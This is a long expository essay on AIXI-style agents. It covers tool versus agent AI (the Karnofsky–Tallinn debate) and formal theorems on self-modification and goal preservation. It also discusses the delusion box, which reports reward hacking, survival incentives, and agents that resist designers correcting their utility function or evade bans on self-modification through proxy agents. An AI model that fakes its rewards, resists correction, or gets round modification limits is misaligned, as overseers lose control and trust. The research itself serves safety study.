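Unlimited thinking doesn't remove the limits on what AIXI can see and do. AIXI might run a factory with 1,000 machines that each need a new setting every cycle, but be able to send only one eight-bit symbol per cycle. A local controller could read all the sensors and adjust all the machines. AIXI would choose better settings if it had the same readings, but it couldn't receive them or send the settings in time. Its best plan may be to install a controller much less intelligent than itself.

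Every helper that AIXI considers is less intelligent than AIXI in this sense. All of its hypotheses about the environment are computable and AIXI isn't, so in the basic theory none of them can include a second AIXI. What Hutter calls a clone would have to be an approximation. AIXI can have successors with better sensors, more hands or a more useful location, but it can't expect any of them to make better decisions from the same information.

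*Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* considers a game that AIXI can win only by restricting its own computation, which AIXI can't do. A human trainer might reward AIXI for always handing such games to subagents, and AIXI could then win without a model of itself. The post concedes that this could require an impossibly intelligent trainer. A commenter added that AIXI might learn the wrong lesson, such as to avoid a human's fear rather than the danger that causes it. The subagent helps in this game because it uses less computation, so it still extends what AIXI can do without improving AIXI's thinking.

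Helpers also complicate comparisons of ability. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To exclude this, they compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which is based on expected reward, has no such exclusion, so an agent that is bad at picking apples can score well on it by being good at ordering robots.

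### A planner that only reports

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer Jaan Tallinn argued about whether a powerful planner had to be an agent. They were discussing the work of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The published record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), covers a phone call on 10 May and emails until 24 June.

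Karnofsky reasoned that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could simply report them. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. On 18 May he wrote out his idea as a short program. It turns the user's request into a utility function *u* and goes through a fixed list *A* of possible actions. For each action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data *D*. It then reports the action with the best predicted outcome:

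$$\text{report}\left(\arg\max_{a\in A}\;u\big(\text{predict}(a,D)\big)\right)$$

The user can study the plan, add constraints and run the program again. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. It could predict the way people do, with better hardware and more data, and it would never need to rewrite itself.

This program looks a lot like AIXI's decision rule, since both predict outcomes, score them and pick the best. AIXI also only outputs symbols, so the instruction to report rather than act doesn't separate them. The difference is that Karnofsky's planner ranks actions by what would happen if someone carried them out, while AIXI ranks its outputs by what will happen after it sends them. Suppose a driver wants the fastest way to the airport. The planner reports the route with the shortest predicted time. An agent rewarded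 for short journeys would send whichever message led to the shortest journey, so it might exaggerate the traffic on a slower road that the driver likes, to keep them off it.

Tallinn worried about the prediction function. He asked what would stop a system from causing harm while it worked on an extremely hard question, for instance by taking over more and more matter to compute with. Karnofsky replied that people can think about an action without performing it, and that computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world. Karnofsky's program contains no step that would seize a computer, so Tallinn's objection depends on whether a sufficiently good predictor could be that simple. Tallinn complained that the prediction function was being used to hide every problem.

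### The master program and the second AI

Early in the exchange, Tallinn had divided such systems into three cases. A system that can't predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware isn't really more powerful than its creators. A system that can predict them, and makes the changes, leads to the familiar runaway self-improvement. A third system could work out improvements but for some reason not make them. Tallinn thought this last case was unstable, because someone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal (his example was minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere). The program would repeatedly query the system for data packets to send to the internet, then send them.

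The master program could be a few lines long, and the predictor would give the same answers as before. But together they would choose outputs for their effects on the world, and if new data came back, they would form an AIXI-style agent. A system that only reports predictions can therefore become one that acts without self-modification or any change to the predictor, which does the difficult computation. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe the "recipe" that AIXI suggests for present-day AI as training a very general predictor and then adding software for planning and decision-making.

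Karnofsky accepted that such a loop would probably turn his planner into an agent, but he thought a program that could only send packets of data might accomplish less than a healthy person with plenty of money. He still thought the program would probably, though not definitely, find a way to overpower people.

He was more doubtful about self-improvement. A planner might invent powerful weapons and cure every disease without being able to improve its own method of prediction. Evolution had developed the human method by trial and error over millions of years, and the planner couldn't repeat that process. Tallinn answered that a non-human mind would probably find easy improvements, because human reasoning was a recent product of evolution, which had worked with unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than clear thinking.

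On 21 June, Tallinn pointed out that an intelligence explosion might not need self-improvement, because it might be enough for the system to program another AI. This is the helper argument applied to successors. The first system's program could stay unchanged while each new system designed a more capable one, so a rule against self-modification wouldn't by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

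Karnofsky replied that his planner could suggest building another AI but couldn't carry out the suggestion. That is true of the program he wrote, but a person could still build the new AI by following the suggestion, and might not understand the code the planner proposed. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect such suggestions. A good plan makes effective use of the resources the planner's owner controls, and the AI itself is one of the most effective.

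Much of the remaining disagreement was about what people would do with a planner. Karnofsky expected owners to keep it under control because they would understand the danger of letting it act freely, and he worried more about an owner who used it to seize power. Tallinn expected development teams to use early systems as programmers, just as programmers use a compiler to compile its own source code. In his last summary, Tallinn described Karnofsky as more than 99% confident that the first human-level AI would be a planner without harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes. Tallinn's own estimate was below 10%, and probably below 1%.

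Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) later brought his criticisms of the institute, including the argument about "tool" AI, to a wider audience. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, reviewed a draft and thought the part about tool AI was mistaken, but admitted that the institute hadn't answered it in clear writing.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then displays that action, and the agent carries it out. The writer Gwern quotes this description in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that economic pressure will push people from tools to agents.

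The main economic argument is that human supervision causes delay. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time that a share-trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The better the program becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. Gwern draws an example from experience with "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch mistakes. Later, the players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

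Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and it can do better whenever actions help. It can choose which data to collect, how long to think and when to consult an outside database. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it gains nothing from choosing how long to think, but choosing what to observe is still useful. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

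The comparison between an agent and a tool concerns performance, so it doesn't answer Karnofsky's argument about safety. An agent that has learned to give only answers may still select those answers for their effects. Gwern's treatment of Google Maps challenges Karnofsky's argument more directly. Drivers who follow the directions change the traffic, and data about that traffic return to the system. Google presumably also tests different versions to see which ones people use most. Even if each route calculation only compares routes, choosing versions this way can favour answers that keep people using the service. The business can therefore reintroduce the feedback that Karnofsky left out of his program.

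Gwern notes that law, unusual situations and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents despite economic pressure, and cites Eric Drexler's contrary argument of 2019 that specialised tools will win economically. Karnofsky's expectation that people would connect planners to the world only when they were very confident of safety has held up poorly so far. Genewein and colleagues count tool use and software for acting in the world among today's standard extensions of language models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

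*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that if people are going to build agents anyway, it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive while the available planners are still weak. Language models that make good plans may be harmless by themselves but give a sudden boost to the first capable agents that use them. This adds a concern about timing to Tallinn's master program, because the better the predictor is when someone adds the loop, the more powerful the resulting agent will be from the start.

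### How far a chain of helpers can go

In a 2012 paper, Hutter considered what would happen if intelligent programs kept designing better computers and better machines to build them. He expected such programs to seek more computing resources, because competition would favour the ones that acquired them. His main point was that faster computers, more machines and greater intelligence are different things.

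If an agent and its environment both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same, and without an outside clock neither could detect the change. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action but has less time to consider it. A faster computer can therefore lead to better decisions, but only if the agent's program uses the extra time well and the agent has enough information to think about.

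There may also be a limit to how good decisions can get. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve, however fast its computer is. A thousand copies of it could play a thousand games at once, but they wouldn't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although finding it takes an impractical amount of computation. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and real agents can only approach that score.

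Hutter showed how the choice of scale can make this approach to an upper limit look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily toward a maximum of 1. If someone measures it as 1/(1 − *I*), the number goes to infinity, although the last improvements in play are tiny. But the upper limit doesn't rule out dramatic effects. Hutter doubted that people were close to it, and he thought a very small advantage might decide a contest between highly intelligent agents, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

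Adding more agents has less predictable results. If extra computers only run more individuals, each individual remains as limited as before, though the group may produce more inventions per year. Hutter allowed that the group might also become more intelligent as a whole, as ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but he saw no clear relation between the number of people involved in a decision and the quality of the result.

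Hutter considered an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, even with better algorithms, but later progress in software makes this less certain. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three per year over the past decade, or about six per year for modern models according to one estimate. These gains have the same effect as adding computers. They don't refute Hutter, however, because researchers made them while their stock of computers was also growing quickly.

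Physical work sets another limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers must wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips. In the earlier example, a faster mind might find a better helper to build, but thinking faster won't shorten the three building steps if they consist of pouring concrete and waiting for it to set.

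## 2011 to 2020: theorems on whether an agent would rewrite itself

An agent that can have a robot built may also be able to have its own program changed. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that almost any sufficiently capable system would try to improve itself and would protect its goals as it did. Between 2011 and 2020, other researchers worked out mathematical versions of his argument for agents modelled on AIXI. They found that whether an agent would behave this way depends on how it values its own future.

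### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk transcript, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a strong reason to look for a more efficient algorithm, which would help it in every later game. But a change that slightly altered its goal would also last, and could spoil every later game by its present standard. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and spell out their goals before changing anything.

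He thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless. If programmers blocked access to the system's machine code, the system would look for a way round the block. If they gave it an aversion to editing its source code, it could build "proxy agents" to run the improved computations, or add a layer of software on top of its program and edit only that layer. Three years later, Tallinn similarly noted that a system could program another AI instead of improving itself.

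Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals, all cases where changing the goal serves the one the agent already has. An agent's utility might depend directly on the contents of its own memory, so that it could score well by changing them. A utility function might take up so much storage that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use. And an agent facing an enemy might give itself a real desire for revenge and make this known, because the threat could deter an attack even if taking revenge would leave the agent worse off.

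Omohundro also described how the chess robot could cheat. If its utility is the number of wins recorded in an internal register, it can raise its utility by increasing that number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what happens in the world.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of cheating in agents closely based on AIXI. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program *d*. The box runs the program on whatever observation the inner environment produces, and the agent receives only the result:

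$$o_t=d(o^{e}_t)$$

Here *o*<sup>e</sup> is the real observation and *o* is the one that reaches the agent. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged, but an agent that has learned about the box can make it output anything, including a perfect reward. A real agent might do the same by reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. The reward-seeker, of which AIXI is a special case, adds up the rewards it receives within its horizon. The goal-seeker gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. The prediction-seeker gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

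Suppose the reward-seeker assigns probability *P* to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if it leaves a real box alone. Rewards can't exceed 1. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, because a real box would supply a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most *P*·r̄ + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

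If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent starts using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, or 91% sure if honest work brings 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

The goal-seeker uses the box if faking success is faster than achieving it. If real success would take ten steps and a convincing fake only three, the goal-seeker will choose the fake when the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker makes the box produce a simple sequence, which is much easier to predict than the real world. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. It already knows the program it sends, so the faked observations teach it nothing about the environment behind the box.

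None of these agents changes its decision rule by using the box. AIXI would follow the same formula as before, and that formula would select the action that corrupts AIXI's percepts. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could do the same, even though it must prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it.

Hibbard suggested a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. He compared this to judging how happy his dogs are, when they are out of sight, from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't change his beliefs about the real world, and likewise such an agent gains nothing from an observation it knows to be fake. However, its designers must describe in advance what it should care about, and the agent must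 then find matching structures in the model it learns. Hibbard worked through two simple examples but didn't prove that the method works for any broad class of agents.

### Why the reward-seeker acts to survive

Ring and Orseau next moved each agent's code into the environment, where both the agent and the environment could read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran whatever code was stored there. This made the agent mortal, in the sense that another program could replace it.

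For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They then considered a reward-seeker with a delusion box whose code could change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. While its original code is running, the reward-seeker can make the box output a reward of 1, so it gets full reward exactly when the survival agent would get full utility. Both agents have the same horizon, so the same behaviour is best for both.

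The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, so it can watch for threats to its code. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer see those threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the box. The prediction-seeker must choose between predictable inputs and the information it needs to survive.

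| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the delusion box | Behaviour when its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Rewards received | Fakes the reward | Acts like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeker | Observing that it has reached its goal | Fakes success | Depends on the goal; may seek safety before using the box |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions | Produces a predictable sequence | Resembles the survival agent, but blinds itself when it uses the box |
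| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out hypotheses | No lasting use | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival isn't enough because the agent still has to find things it doesn't know. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the most suitable design for a general AI. Their conclusion is about whether the agent does what it was defined to do, not whether people would like the experiments it might run.

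The argument that the reward-seeker matches the survival agent also covers only an agent that already knows its environment completely and has only one possible replacement. Ring and Orseau expected learning agents to behave similarly in the long run, but they presented their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" because they hadn't proved them all rigorously.

Wanting to survive can also stop an agent from learning. In one example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the survival agent considers this danger likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the danger later disappeared, the agent wouldn't find out, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests the punishment it expects.

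### Hibbard's proof that an ideal agent keeps its policy

Hibbard's paper also proves that, under certain conditions, an ideal agent will choose not to rewrite itself. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats the proof and examines what happens without those conditions.

In his set-up, a policy π looks at the history *h* and chooses both an action *a*′ and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. The agent values a policy by the utility it expects from this whole chain of choices:

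$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao)$$

The function *u* gives the utility of a history, and ρ is the agent's estimate of how likely each observation *o* is. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The optimal policy π* chooses the action and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard proved that π* will keep choosing itself if three conditions hold:

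- The environment can reach the agent only through observations and actions.
- The agent has enough resources to calculate the values exactly.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π* replaced itself with another policy. The replacement would need a strictly higher value, and since this value is an average over the possible next observations, the replacement would have to do better than π* after at least one of them. But π* would respond to that observation by choosing the best available combination of action and next policy, so no other policy could do better.

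The result also applies to changes in the utility function and the discount factor. But an agent can't use its present model of the world to discover that another would predict the future better, so it has to test both against past observations. Hibbard therefore treats improvements to the model as a built-in part of the agent, like AIXI's elimination of failed programs, rather than as actions the agent chooses for their utility.

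Some agents that appear to change their goals have a fixed utility function. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given the history. Suppose the agent at first considers it equally likely that it should value apples or pears, and later becomes 90% sure that it should value apples. Its behaviour will change, but Hibbard points out that the weighted average is a single function of the history, so the agent's utility function has not changed.

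### What happens without Hibbard's conditions

If the environment can read the agent's code, it can offer a reward for changing it. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything except some default action. If the agent expects a total utility of 8 from accepting and 6 from refusing, it will accept and destroy its own decision rule. If it was wrong about the offer, it will get very little and have no way to recover. Omohundro's example of the desire for revenge also requires that others can see inside the agent, because the threat works only if enemies can learn of the agent's new goal.

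The environment might also change the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, showed that in some such environments, only truly random behaviour is optimal. Hibbard describes one in which every deterministic reward-seeker always gets 0, while an agent that chooses at random from *n* actions averages 1/*n*. A deterministic agent would therefore get more reward on average by switching to random choices.

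An agent can't always tell whether something has altered its memory. Hibbard suggests keeping cryptographic keys in a small secure memory and using them to check the rest, but this restores only part of the missing protection. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines agents that the environment computes and can modify, which leaves no protected boundary.

Limited resources give an agent another reason to rewrite itself. If it can only approximate Hibbard's formulas, it could gain from switching to a faster or more accurate program, and the proof no longer rules out that switch.

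Hibbard illustrates the value of resources with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player with enough computing power to predict its opponent will always win. In Hibbard's simulations, the winner of a game gained memory and the loser gave some up. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually had all the memory and the other could never recover. More frequent random choices made the contest stable, since a player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability wins half its games on average.

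If an agent can rewrite itself without a strict gain in value, it may replace its policy with any other of equal value. This is harmless if the values are correct. But an agent that ignores the effects of a replacement may assign a disastrous program the same value as its current one.

### Learning what more computing power is worth

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes an agent that learns the value of upgrades from experience, since it can't calculate that value in advance. At time *t*, the agent looks back at each earlier step *i* and scores it by the utility that followed:

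$$ov_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The denominator corrects for recent steps having a shorter record after them. Hibbard also rounds the scores so that they can take only finitely many values.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent normally gets a utility of 0.4 per step. It orders a faster processor, gets a utility of 0 in that step, and then gets 1 in each of the next two. The score for ordering the processor is (0 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 0.875, or about 0.86. Three ordinary steps would have given a score of 0.8. The agent has evidence that the upgrade was worthwhile, although it never worked out what the faster processor would compute.

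The agent adds these scores to its record of observations and looks for the most probable program that accounts for both. It uses this program to predict the score of each possible next action, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't plan any further ahead, so it doesn't need to assume which program will make its later choices. Hibbard mentions a similar relationship in chess, where Ferreira found that a program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches, so one can estimate the strength of a deeper-searching program before building it.

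This method gives little information about a type of upgrade the agent has never seen. Hibbard suggests a training period in which designers force the agent to undergo various improvements and kinds of damage, so that it can learn their effects. The agent could also learn from other agents' upgrades. Even so, experience with ten faster processors may be a poor guide to a complete redesign of the agent's program. Hibbard accepts that safety claims about such agents may have to rest on statistical confidence rather than proof.

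### Three ways to value a changed self

Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this left open what other optimal policies might do. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter took up this question in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step.

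The agent can modify itself in any way at any time. Everitt and his colleagues assume that these changes have no direct effect on percepts and that no utility function rewards or punishes them, which excludes bargains such as the simpleton gambit. They don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

They found that the agent's behaviour depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy it expects to follow later. In the definitions below, *t* is the time of the decision, *a*<sub>k</sub> is the action at step *k*, and *h*′ is the history after the next percept. *Q* is the value of an action, *V* is the value of a history, and 𝔼 is an average over the possible percepts.

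A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have installed by then:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]$$

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will make all the later choices, whatever it installs:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]$$

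A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the policy it installs, π<sub>k+1</sub>, will make the later choices:

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\big]$$

Everitt and his colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play averages 0.5 per step by the original utility function, while careless play averages 0.1. The highest possible total is 10. After the swap, the agent has no reason to play well, so suppose it plays carelessly.

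| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of swapping its goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 1.4 is the sum of 0.5 for one last good move and 0.9 for all the careless play that follows. Any of the three agents would actually achieve 1.4 by the original standard if it made the swap.

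The theorem about hedonistic agents generalises the top row of the table. A policy that always installs the constant utility function is optimal, whatever else it does, because it gets the maximum score at every future step. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent would then resist being switched off. At worst, it would care only about surviving to keep getting that score and could be hard to stop, but it might equally be indifferent.

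Everitt and his colleagues proved that an ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification. Its calculation doesn't include the installed program, so the agent may replace itself with a useless program and expect no loss. They note that agents designed on the assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant. AIXI's formula makes this assumption, since it treats every later action as the agent's own choice.

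According to the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof is that installing a policy that would act worse after some possible percept has a lower expected value than keeping the first policy, so an optimal agent won't install it. The same reasoning applies to whichever policy is in charge at the next step.

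A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to reach the same decisions with less computation. It may also install a program that would act badly in situations the agent will never meet. Its code can therefore change completely while the quality of its actual choices stays the same. This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy and needs no rule about ties.

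The theorem is not very surprising, because the realistic value function already measures what the designers want, including the effects of self-modification. Everitt and his colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". The other two theorems are more informative. They show that an agent has Omohundro's drive to preserve its goals only if it can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. The model assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real agent would have to learn.

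A realistic agent may still use a delusion box. The chess player won't replace its goal of winning, but it might alter the program that reports the results. Keeping its original goal can also be a problem, because the agent will resist if its designers later try to correct a mistake in the utility function. It may also remove any exploration they built in, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

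A similar problem arises if the agent's utility function is meant to change as the agent learns what people value. Futures in which the agent keeps its current function score higher under that function, so the agent has a reason to stop the learning. Dewey's weighted average avoids this because the function itself never changes.

Hibbard had encountered the same difficulty with his self-modelling agent. If the agent always judges actions by people's present values, but its definition requires it to update those values later, it may delete the update. In his solution, the agent scores each past action by the values people held just before it. The agent also scores any action as zero if it raised the score by changing the people, since otherwise the agent would have an incentive to make them easier to please.

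### How small errors can grow

Everitt's theorem about realistic agents applies to agents that always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly as safe depends on the kind of error it makes. Self-modification can greatly increase the damage if the agent chooses slightly worse actions than the best available, but not if it chooses perfectly on the basis of a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount factor.

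They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible value by at most ε. If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards, compared with letting its first policy choose at that step, is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The bound comes from discounting. A loss of 1 at step *t* counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup> at the first step, so a large loss far in the future can look like a small error when the agent chooses its successor. The second term is the highest total utility an agent can get, so the agent can't lose more than that.

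Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The highest possible total is then 10, and the most the agent can lose is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 from step 45 on. With γ at 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and the agent could lose all of it from step 689 on.

Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this bound. In a simple world, action 1 always brings a utility of 1 and action 0 brings nothing. Each policy installs the next one in a long series. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the policies choose action 1 for the first 44 steps and action 0 from then on. Measured from the first step, the loss is 0.097, within the permitted error. Measured from step 45, the agent loses all the utility it could still have gained.

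An agent with a fixed program and the same limit on its errors can't deteriorate like this, because its program has to come within 0.1 of the best value at every step, including step 45. The self-modifying agent had to meet that standard only when it chose the first policy in the series, not under the later policies.

The bound also applies only to the average loss over possible percepts, so the loss after a rare percept can be far greater. Suppose some first percept has a probability of 1%, and the agent installs a program that always chooses wrongly after seeing it. The loss after that percept is 9, but the expected loss is only 0.09, which is still within the permitted error.

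Setting ε to zero gives a shorter proof of the theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues say the theorem should exclude percept sequences with zero probability. This exclusion makes no difference under Everitt's original assumptions, which give every percept a positive probability.

The other three kinds of error have fixed limits that don't grow with time:

| Error | Limit on the loss | Example |
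|---|---|---|
| Utility function wrong by at most ε at each step | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
| Probabilities of percepts wrong by at most ε | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 out of 10, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
| Discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ* | About (2(γ*)<sup>k</sup> − 1) / (1 − γ*), where γ<sup>k</sup> = ½ | About 87 out of 100, with γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99 |

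Self-modification doesn't make these errors worse, though they can still do serious harm. A short-sighted agent can lose 87 out of 100, but an equally short-sighted agent with a fixed program could lose just as much. An agent with one of these errors still chooses perfectly by its own mistaken standard, so it won't install a program that does worse by that standard, and its mistake stays the same size. If an agent has several kinds of error at once, their limits add up, and even a small error in choosing brings back the term that grows exponentially.

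All these figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They suggest studying models in which large errors are less likely than small ones. The agent in their model can also install any program at any time, and no human operator ever corrects it. A real system might have limits on how it can modify itself, and an operator might correct it.

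How much the result matters also depends on why the designers made the agent discount the future. If they care as little about step 45 as the discounting implies, they have lost less than 0.1 by their own standard. But if they used discounting only to make planning easier, and care about step 45 as much as step 1, the loss is very large. Tětek and colleagues think the second case is more likely. They also think that telling the agent it is fallible might not help, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

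## 2014: the objection that AIXI cannot recognise itself in the world

The theorems of 2011 to 2020 concern agents with an explicit option to install a new program, which Hutter's formula for AIXI lacks. In 2014, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argued that this makes AIXI a poor model of any machine that could break, change or improve. Both drew on earlier arguments by Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders. They published on the discussion site LessWrong, where several of the best objections to their arguments appear in the comments.

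### Why AIXI plans as if it will always be AIXI

AIXI plans as if it will choose every later action up to the horizon by the same rule. Its formula averages over everything the environment might do, but not over the ways something else might come to choose AIXI's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Theorists call such an agent dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the same comparison and adds that the player never has to think about himself, because he is trying to improve his play, not his brain.

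A computer running an approximation of AIXI would be part of the world it acts on. One LessWrong commenter imagined a laser cutting such a computer in half. A program in AIXI's mixture could simulate the laser, the broken chips and the severed wire. But when AIXI used that program to plan, its formula would still have it choose a new action for every cycle after the cut, even if the simulated world ignored them.

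### The anvil

In Bensinger's best-known example, someone finds a portal to a universe with enough computing power to run AIXI. The owners reward AIXI for scientific exploration. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

AIXI may have little reason not to drop the anvil. Suppose it has 100 cycles left and expects a reward of 0.5 in each, or 50 in all. One program that fits its history predicts that life in the laboratory will go on as usual after the anvil lands. Another, ten bits longer, predicts that the rewards will stop for good. The longer program has 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight, so dropping the anvil lowers the expected reward by only about 0.05. AIXI will go ahead if it expects the experiment to reveal anything worth more than that.

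Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defended this argument in a dialogue between "Rob", who represents him and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes adding a special symbol for death to the 0s and 1s that AIXI receives, or adding programs that halt. Rob answers that AIXI still wouldn't consider death likely, because a program that reproduces the past and then outputs the death symbol forever will always be longer than some program that reproduces the past and then carries on as before.

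Xia replies that a learner that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect a 2 and then perhaps an endless run of 0s, so Solomonoff's method can predict a permanent blank. Rob concedes this, but doubts that an agent's memories would ever follow such a neat countdown before it jumped off a cliff. In the agent's experience, every run of 0s has eventually been followed by a 1. He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, and asks what probability that person should assign to the next attempt ending the universe.

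### Whether death is missing from AIXI's hypotheses

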